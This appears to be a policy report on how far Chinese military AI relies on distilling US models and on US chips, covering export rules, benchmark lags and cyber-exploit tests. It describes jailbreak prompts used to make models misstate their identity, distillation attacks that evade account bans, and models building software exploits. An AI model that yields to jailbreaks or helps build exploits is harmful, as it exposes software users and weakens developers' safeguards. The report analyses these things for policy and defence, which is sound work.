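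Post-training needs much less data than pretraining. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that the company fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them with R1's reasoning written out. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek are almost a fifth of that number, and MiniMax's 13 million are about 16 times as many. The examples mainly teach the base model how to use what it learned in pretraining, for instance to check a result before answering or to read an error message before changing the code again.

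The same paper found that, for small models, copying a strong reasoning model was cheaper and more effective than learning to reason by trial and error. DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which then solved 47% of the problems in a demanding American mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek instead fine-tuned on R1's answers solved 73%, and did not need a large reinforcement-learning run. PLA units that run models on a single server benefit from this kind of saving.

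The teacher in that experiment was R1, a Chinese model that DeepSeek had to build first. According to the paper, DeepSeek started with its own V3 base model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. Reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples, raised the share of the competition problems the model solved from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek then added a few thousand worked examples and other data to produce R1. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute calls R1 the product of the first widely known distillation attack and points to DeepSeek's statement that it used external data to improve the model, but that data need not have come from an American model. If the reported results are accurate, DeepSeek could train a model to reason well without a teacher, and any examples from American models made R1 better or quicker to build.

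Distillation cannot supply the base model or the chips to train it. A company also cannot use it to steal a model outright, as Toner explains, because the model's answers do not contain its weights. Distillation is mainly a way to get data, and is one part of a longer training process. A student model can also fail where its teacher would not. An early mistake in a long task leaves it in a situation that the teacher's successful answers never covered, so it has to rely on whatever it learned elsewhere. A company can distil only a model it can access, so it has to wait for each American release.

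### Signs of distillation in the models themselves

Researchers can also look for signs of distillation in a model's answers instead of counting accounts. Lee and colleagues, a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tried two methods in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). They compared models' answers with GPT-4o's in style, structure and content. They also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training, to see whether a model would contradict its official identity. Cheung reports that under these prompts Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. Those two models and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus ranked at or near the top of the team's scale of suspected distillation.

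Cheung takes these results as showing that Chinese models have learned from Western ones. In a broad sense they surely have, but a model identifying itself as Claude is weak evidence that its developer deliberately distilled Claude. A language model has no memory of its training, so when asked who it is, it generates a likely answer. The web contains many conversations in which an AI assistant identifies itself as ChatGPT or Claude, and a model could learn to do the same from them in pretraining even if its developer never sent Anthropic a request. A jailbreak bypasses the later training that would normally make the model give the right name.

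The test can also miss real distillation, because a company that deliberately collects millions of answers can delete every mention of Claude with a simple search. Similar answers are also weak evidence of distillation, since two companies that train on much the same web pages will get similar models.

Suspicion about Kimi K3 began with a screenshot in which the model introduced itself as Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, then analysed many of K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This is better evidence than a single screenshot, which could be a fluke or a forgery. If K3 identified itself as Claude much more often than other models trained on web data from the same year, pretraining would be a less likely explanation, but the rate would still not show how much K3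 had gained from Claude's outputs.

A company can watermark its model's text by making the model favour certain words in a secret statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Another model trained on enough of that text may pick up the pattern. According to Cheung, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. These watermarks would be much better evidence than a name if outside researchers could repeat the test.

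### How much the companies gain

The scale and sophistication of the distillation effort are evidence that American models' outputs help Chinese companies, but they only weakly support the agencies' inference that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. At Fable's price, 32 billion tokens would cost about $1.6 million, and less through shared subscriptions. A company that spends far more than that on training would pay it for even a modest improvement, so the effort is not evidence that Chinese companies need the outputs.

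Toner, who has no product to sell, told the Senate that the public evidence did not show how significant distillation was. She thought it helped Chinese developers at least somewhat but was unlikely to be the main reason they stayed close behind, and she called Chinese engineers innovative. Cheung's judgement is similar. Saif Khan puts the effect much higher, estimating that the capability gap could almost double without distillation. To support the higher view, Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories distil to avoid building their own supply of training data. This is more persuasive than the American companies' own statements because it comes from the Chinese side, but the researcher described distillation as a way to save effort, not as a necessity.

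Zhipu's newest open-weight model reportedly matches Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Zhipu could hardly have collected many answers from it. Zhipu may have learned from Fable 5, which according to Engadget brought some of the abilities of Mythos to the public, or from the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 data that the agencies describe. But distillation of Mythos Preview cannot fully explain the new model's skill, and Zhipu's own training probably contributed a good deal.

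The most direct way to measure the effect of distillation would be to train the same model twice at the scale of a leading laboratory, once with American outputs and once without, but no company has published such a comparison. The most reasonable estimate for now is that distillation saves Chinese companies substantial time and money in post-training, especially in reasoning and programming, and that it matters more to companies with few engineers and little data of their own than to the strongest laboratories.

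### Measures against distillation

American companies can try to keep distillers out or detect those who get in. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had often exploited. It also looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. The agencies recommend watching for subscriptions that run around the clock or reach their maximum use as soon as they open. Since April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because a distiller blocked by one company may move to another.

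Resellers make distillation hard to block. They buy access through many accounts, resell it to Chinese customers, and mix distillation with ordinary requests. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and whenever the company banned an account, a new one replaced it. According to NDTV, OpenAI's memo suggests that the company's blocking had not ended the practice either. Toner warns that stricter checks also catch honest customers, and a company that demands too much proof of identity may lose them to a competitor.

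US companies can also make their models' answers less useful for training by hiding or shortening the reasoning, varying the style, or quietly sending suspicious accounts to a weaker model. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which could harm legitimate customers suspected by mistake. The agencies say Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such defences. This is easy for programming and mathematics, because they can run the code or compare the result with a known solution. Altered answers would therefore work better where quality is a matter of judgement, such as in legal writing.

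American companies have little legal protection so far. Their terms forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs, but a company in Shanghai may have little to fear from an American contract claim. Several experts whom Shen quotes point out that a model's output is not under copyright. In a paper that Cheung describes, Han Shuo of Xiangtan University in China argues that distillation takes a model's capabilities, whereas copyright protects expression. Han proposes that Beijing let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, whether or not the owners agree.

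In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require the government to assess distillation attacks, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The White House memo of the same week included no penalties, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. It mainly promised to share information with companies and help them coordinate their defences. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted the plan would frighten any Chinese laboratory. Sanctions might hurt a company with foreign customers and investors, such as Alibaba, more than one that sells mostly in China.

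Even if American companies blocked all new access, Chinese companies would keep the billions of tokens they have already stored. These would lose value as American models improved but would remain useful for training smaller models. Chinese companies could also look for American training data elsewhere. Toner mentions that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies data to leading American laboratories. A Chinese laboratory can also train on the outputs of another Chinese model that was itself trained on outputs from Claude or GPT, and no American company would see that traffic.

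## US chips and computing power in Chinese military AI

A Chinese company can rely on American chips without relying on American models. ByteDance's ban on distillation, for example, does not affect which chips it trains on. Conversely, a laboratory could collect answers from Claude and train its own model on them using only Huawei's chips.

OpenAI or Anthropic can cut off access to its models by closing an account, but stopping chips takes export licences, customs checks or rules for data centres, and these work best before the chips arrive. Chips are also scarcer than model outputs. Any number of laboratories can copy a file of stored answers, but each chip can do only a limited amount of work in a day, so the number of chips that reach China matters a great deal.

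McFaul and Bresnick describe two ways in which American chips help the PLA. PLA units run Chinese models that companies such as DeepSeek trained on those chips, and they also try to get the chips for themselves. Washington has to keep tens of thousands of chips from the companies to hold back their models, but it may have to stop a shipment of two servers to keep a PLA laboratory from getting chips of its own.

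### What the PLA has asked for

The PLA laboratory that wanted to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B in May 2025 asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were under American export controls. A notice from July 2025 was for a server with H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". In July 2024, a PLA unit wanted to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. A core-hour is usually one hour's work by one core of an ordinary processor, so 10 million core-hours is equivalent to about 1,140 cores running for a year. That many cores would fit in ten or twenty servers.

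McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware from 2023 to 2026, but say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use from the documents.

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) is the source of a larger collection, the 3,800 computing records that Tom's Hardware described. They come from military and government bodies and date from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name a particular chip. The A100, which dates from 2020, appears in 177 and the H100 in 58. These records have the same limit as the smaller collection, since they show only that suppliers agreed to deliver the chips and do not document the final delivery, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, nevertheless announced the findings as proof that the PLA had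 been "acquiring" the chips. Some suppliers surely did deliver, since military researchers have filed patents that describe work on A100s.

The largest contract in WireScreen's collection, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, the cluster would have fewer than 4,000. Other requests were much smaller, and not all were for AI. One cyber unit wanted four A100 servers able to run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses and doesn't need AI. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, thinks the unit might also have used the servers to train an AI system for hacking.

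The controls hindered the PLA's purchases. Costello told The New York Times that the Jiangnan Institute, a military computing institute in Wuxi, failed to complete some purchases after the controls of 2022 and 2023 and had to advertise them again in another form. He estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt. It lowered some technical requirements, bought through shell companies, and put Nvidia chips in servers from approved Chinese brands. The PLA's logistics force also gave Paratera, a Chinese computing company, a contract worth about $2.8 million for time on Paratera's chips. US customs officers cannot intercept anything in such a deal, because the chips are already in a Chinese data centre and the PLA only sends tasks to them.

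### Nvidia's answer and the shift to Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build its military. Nvidia has a large financial interest in selling to China. Customers headquartered there provided $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of its revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

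McFaul and Bresnick answer that the PLA keeps requesting the chips regardless of its security concerns. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took the same view in November 2026. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports the commission's finding that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, still lag behind Nvidia. SANA reports that the commission cited CSET's April research on the PLA's purchases, so it does not independently confirm them.

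The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The notices contradict Huang if he meant that the PLA avoids American chips, but they do not show that the PLA needs them. An army might also refuse to put an adversary's chips in a missile battery but accept them in a university laboratory.

Reuters found 35 patent applications, filed over two years, in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and seven civilian universities with defence ties referred to Nvidia's A100 chips. The same institutions filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether they had bought the A100s before the US banned their export to China. Zhu Qichao, a colonel at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected the university's AI research "to some degree".

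Contracts for working systems lean more towards Huawei. Sunny Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA relied more on contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, though Reuters could not independently confirm this. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, may also work on classified projects, according to Cheung and Lau. PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on weaker Chinese chips. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick read also require domestic technology, but a "domestic" server may contain an Nvidia chip.

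Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, says China has enough of its own chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Such a surplus is hard to believe. Capacity (2026) reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were all rushing to order Huawei's Ascend 950 in April 2026, when supply was already short. Still, Beijing could supply the army first. Rizzo also argues that advanced AI typically runs on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA has requested. Such numbers matter for training the largest models and serving millions of customers, but a headquarters that runs a finished model needs very few chips.

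### Running a model and training one

To process one token, a model does about two calculations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses. In training, the chips must also work out how to change each weight, which roughly triples the work. If N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens, then:

Calculations to train ≈ 6 × N × D

Calculations to run ≈ 2 × N for each token read or written

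Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reports that its LongCat 2.0 model has 1.6 trillion weights, uses only about 48 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that the training run took about 10²⁵ calculations. Running the model takes about 96 billion calculations per token, so the chips could have processed about 105 trillion tokens with the same number of calculations.

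A headquarters that sent LongCat 5,000 requests a day, each using 2,000 tokens, would need almost 29,000 years to use as much computing power as the training run did. A thousand such headquarters would need almost 29 years.

A unit needs enough memory to hold the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, DeepSeek-70B takes 140 gigabytes, which fits on two of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted have about nine times as much memory as the weights need. The laboratory may have wanted to get faster answers, run several copies of the model, or fine-tune it on its own data.

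Agents use far more computing power than a question-and-answer tool. A thousand cyber agents that each generated 50 tokens a second continuously would produce 4.3 billion tokens a day. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the larger version of DeepSeek's V4 model, or roughly 200 to 300 million per chip. At that rate, the thousand agents would need 14 to 22 chips. The true number would be several times higher, because his totals include prompts, which chips process much faster than they generate answers, but it would still be a small purchase for an army.

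Huawei's chips are also less of a handicap for running models than for training them. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time moving weights out of memory, and Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory than in raw calculation. Training needs more calculation, and thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow machine can hold up the rest. Cunningham's estimates compare recent Ascend chips with Nvidia's GB300:

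| Measure | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 |
| Raw calculation and running models | About 3–5 |
| Training a frontier model | About 8–10 |

These are engineering estimates, partly based on a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talking to investors. Liang reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham thinks that many Huawei chips could meet DeepSeek's current customer demand and do much of its post-training, but he found no proof that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei chips. In 2025, the company dropped a plan to train its R2 model on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*.

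Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without a serious failure, something DeepSeek could not do. Nobody outside the company has verified the claim, but Cunningham finds the account technically consistent. LongCat performs well below the leading models. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips would take about 49 days to train a model the size of Kimi K3, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. A developer must also run many smaller experiments first, and the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the total computing power used.

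Chip limits therefore mainly affect the next model. With fewer chips, Chinese laboratories can try fewer ideas and must wait longer for each result, so the PLA gets its next open-weight model later or gets a worse one.

### How many chips China can get

The best-known comparison of supply is a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic uses both figures in its case for tighter controls. They come from *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Chris McGuire, a former State Department official. McGuire also argues for keeping the controls, but the figures are from his generous case for Huawei, which assumes that the company makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His middle case assumes half as many chips and puts Huawei at only 1% of Nvidia's output by 2027.

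The generous case now looks closer to the truth. By June 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make millions of chips that year, according to The New York Times. If Huawei makes two million and Nvidia makes the 6.75 million that McGuire assumed, Huawei will make 30% as many chips as Nvidia. McGuire's figure of 4% for Huawei's share then implies that the average Nvidia chip calculates about seven times as fast as the average Huawei chip. Liang's ratio of four to one for running models would raise Huawei's share to about 7%. Neither figure includes chips from Cambricon and smaller Chinese makers, or Google's and Amazon's own chips.

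Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing its chips. American and allied controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and McGuire thinks Huawei's manufacturer is limited to a process that Nvidia last used for the A100. Fast memory is also scarce. In 2023 and 2024, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million chip dies for Huawei in breach of the controls, so some of Huawei's recent output may not reflect what Chinese factories can do.

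China can add to this supply with American chips. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale do not seem to have happened. Beijing has told its laboratories to limit their use of foreign chips, and Nvidia says that American restrictions have shut it out of China's data-centre market, according to the Greek newspaper *Ta Nea*.

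Nvidia's $7.9 billion from Chinese customers may be consistent with this, because a company headquartered in China can take delivery elsewhere. McGuire told The New York Times that a policy change had let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Nvidia's best chips legally. On 31 May 2026, the government said that such sales needed a licence.

Smugglers also supply an unknown number of chips. *Ta Nea* cites a Reuters finding that Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion use restricted Nvidia chips. If all that money went on servers at $40,000 per chip, it would pay for about 75,000 chips, more than Meituan used for LongCat. The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, over possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies shipping advanced chips into China, according to CBN's *Nvidia CEO Resigns as Spying Scandal Shows China Intends to Win*.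 In December 2026, Huang told senators he believed there were cases of computers "being smuggled with our chips in it", according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

### Rented chips and the November rules

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, including Malaysia. For years, US export controls largely did not cover this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing time was not exporting, because the customer received no goods, software or technology.

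On 16 November 2026, the department released rules to close this gap, and they took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rules also cover foreign firms that train models for such companies. Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, but recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

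The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles), or about 750 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take about 13 months to repeat LongCat's training run and more than two and a half years to complete one the size of Kimi K3's, both longer than any company would spend training a frontier model.

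It could still do a lot of post-training. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend most of their time running separate copies of a model as they attempt tasks, and those copies exchange little data. The department adds up capacity across data centres only if they are linked, so a company might rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected places. The rules therefore probably hamper pretraining more than post-training, although post-training takes a growing share of the computing power.

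The department may also have trouble defending the new rules in court. It had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and WilmerHale notes that it now seems to claim that power in the rules anyway. Even if the rules survive, they will do little about PLA units that rent computing power from Paratera, whose chips are already in China.

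### Whether controls speed up China's own chips

Critics of the controls argue that a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips then improve with the extra money and customers. An article from Brookings, a Washington think-tank, recommends letting the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips, but not their best, to weaken that incentive.

Some recent events fit this argument. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips, and China's largest technology companies then competed to buy them. Engineers who rewrite software for Ascend make it easier for the next company to leave Nvidia. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and have still achieved little. The programmes did begin years earlier, but the claim that they have achieved little looks less secure after LongCat.

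However, more orders do not quickly produce more chips when factories lack the machines and memory to fill existing orders. If the controls on chipmaking equipment hold, extra demand will not let Huawei make many more chips for some years. By McGuire's figures, sales of millions of H200s would have given Chinese laboratories more computing power until at least 2028, even if those sales had stopped Huawei's growth completely. The critics' case is stronger after 2028. In May 2026, Huawei announced an advance that it says will let it make cutting-edge chips within five years. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts.

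Letting Nvidia sell more chips to China would probably not change the PLA's preference for domestic ones, since Chinese regulations already encourage it to buy domestic technology. But the export controls may have helped the PLA in one respect. DeepSeek could not count on getting Nvidia's chips, so it made V4 run well on Huawei's, which PLA contractors increasingly advertise. A unit with Huawei servers can install such a model with less adaptation, which could shorten the time from release to adoption even if the controls delayed the release.

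## Would Chinese progress slow without US models?

In most published comparisons from 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to eight months. Distillation may explain why the gap is so short, but so may good engineering. Skills that American companies have kept from Chinese users, such as the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to build complete cyber exploits, are better evidence of how much distillation matters. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

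### How far behind Chinese models are

To measure the gap between models in months, Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. On this measure, open-weight models trailed by about three months on average up to October 2025, and by about four months since January 2026. The figures include open-weight models from every country, though most of the leading ones are now Chinese.

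The US government's figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its method draws on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. From the pattern of successes and failures, CAISI estimates how able each model is and how difficult each task is. In a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) explain that 400 extra points on the scale mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In its simplest form:

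odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about a 91% chance when its ability is 400 points higher. CAISI plots the best American models' scores by release date and draws a trend line through them. A Chinese model's lag is the time since that line passed the model's score.

The British institute, AISI, uses a simpler method for cyber skills. It finds the American model whose results most resemble the Chinese model's and compares their release dates. One of its test sets contains 70 narrow tasks, such as breaking a cipher or working out how a program functions. Another simulates whole networks. In one simulation, "The Last Ones", the model has to attack a company network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gives the network results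 less weight because they come from fewer scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A model with the necessary cyber skills may also fail the network tests because it loses track of a long plan.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and finished testing Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* includes CAISI's September estimate for GLM-5.3.

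| Chinese model | Skills | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | About 5 months | The Decoder, from AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall (level with GPT-5.2) | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber (level with Claude Opus 4.6) | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | About 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | About 7 months | AISI |
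| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months | The Straits Times, from NIST |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills has narrowed. On Epoch's general index, it has widened slightly. These shifts of a month or two mean little because the measures themselves differ by at least as much. V4 Pro is eight months behind on one and five on another.

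The figures also leave out private models. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, so the open-weight gap may exaggerate how far behind they are. But the PLA wants models it can run on its own machines, so the open-weight gap is the relevant one for it.

### Why copying and independent work look alike

Suppose a Chinese laboratory made all its progress by distillation. After each American release, it might spend two months collecting the new model's answers and another two training and testing its own model. Its models would come out four months after the American ones, however fast the Americans moved. If the Americans stopped releasing better models, the laboratory's progress would end about four months later.

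Now suppose a second laboratory used no American outputs, but followed the same well-known methods with fewer chips. A model's ability grows with "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If effective compute grows equally fast in both countries, the laboratory with less of it reaches each level a fixed time later:

lag in years = log(US compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

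If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a Chinese laboratory with a quarter of its American rival's effective compute is about seven months behind. These numbers are only illustrative, but a laboratory could trail by the observed gap without copying anything. If the American laboratory stopped advancing, the Chinese one would keep going and catch up after about seven months.

Chinese laboratories can also learn from an American release without copying the model's answers. A new model shows them that a skill is achievable, which saves them from using scarce chips on ideas that fail. American companies cannot remove this benefit by closing accounts, but it would shrink if their own progress slowed.

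### Observations that would separate them

| Observation | If progress comes mainly from copying | If progress is mainly independent |
|---|---|---|
| American companies close off their models for a long time | Chinese progress slows within months | Little changes |
| Chinese and American models take the same tests | Chinese models rarely beat the models they learned from | Chinese models lead on some skills |
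| American companies hide a skill or refuse to sell it | The gap is much wider on that skill | The gap is about the same |

Nobody has yet observed a long closure of US models. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a day later, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, but it must have finished the model before the restriction. The closure was also too short to slow anyone's training, since Fable 5 was open to the public by 1 July.

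Chinese companies do report some leads. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu ran the comparison itself and may have used the public versions of the American models, whose safeguards can make them refuse cyber tasks. The two government institutes test American models with the safeguards off. CyberGym is also becoming too easy to show differences between the best models. jc-aiwiki, a set of third-party notes on Epoch's work, lists it among the tests on which Mythos Preview was already near the maximum.

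Chinese models score higher than many American models on general tests, but lower than the best ones. On an index of economically useful tasks from the research firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both scored 60 in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, and OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory that copied US models well could get the Chinese results, but so could one that worked independently with fewer chips.

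In late 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models answered science questions nearly as well as American ones. But in software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved 20–80% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. This pattern is consistent with DeepSeek copying American models, because a lab can collect a model's answer to a science question in one exchange, while repairing a large program takes a long series of actions. However, scientific facts are also on the open web, so DeepSeek could have learned them there.

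The contrast is sharper for Kimi K3. It was within three points of Opus 5 on the general index, but UK AISI / CAISI found it far behind on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to progress from triggering it to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 never reached that last stage, while the best American models reached it for 20 flaws on average. In "The Last Ones", K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5.

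American companies put safeguards on their public models to block such work, so distillers can see little of this skill. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of SapienX, argues that distillation transfers "selected capabilities" without bringing independence from frontier AI (SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026)). K3's results fit that description, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put little effort into cyber training. Zhipu did put effort into it, so its next model will be a better test.

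### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in important software. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and later published its weights. The comparison between the two models comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September. The report is almost certainly the one that the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China attribute to an unnamed American developer. Cole McFaul, one of its authors, appears to be the McFaul of the CSET procurement studies, so those studies and Anthropic's report are not entirely independent.

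*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. In Anthropic's second test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution on 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash also scored zero.

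Four successes are too few to prove much. But Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised because nobody had published them. It found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

CAISI's assessment of 17 September partly supports Anthropic's, since it also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. The security firm Irregular agreed, but its results show that the frontier had moved well ahead of GLM-5.3. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Mythos Preview, the American model that Zhipu matched in August, dates from April.

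Zhipu therefore took about four months to match a model whose answers it could not easily collect. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind models on general sale. If Chinese companies needed the leading model's answers to progress, the delay should have been longer for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld, but it apparently was not.

### Other explanations for Zhipu's result

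Zhipu attributes all of the improvement to more post-training of the base model it used for GLM-5.2, according to the announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). KrASIA reports that in Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. These scores are much higher than 12% because they give credit for the earlier stages of an exploit. The two government institutes also measured 24% for GLM-5.2, which makes Zhipu's figure for GLM-5.3 more believable.

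A laboratory can train this skill without a teacher model. In reinforcement learning, software can automatically check whether the model has crashed the target program, read memory it should not see, or run its own code, and reward the model for each stage. Axios reports that Zhipu had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Zhipu calls the skill "emergent", meaning it appeared as the company expanded its general training. If either account is right, the improvement is largely Zhipu's own.

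But Zhipu may also have used answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in its post-training, as the US agencies allege. AISI ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Fable 5 was also publicly available for six weeks before Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, which was long enough for Zhipu to distil it.

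Two findings weaken this explanation. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, so a model trained on GPT-5.5's answers would still have been far behind Mythos Preview. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5, yet K3 never managed to run its own code on ExploitBench. Training on Fable's answers alone therefore does not seem to be enough to make a model good at developing exploits, although Moonshot had less time than Zhipu and may not have asked Fable about exploits.

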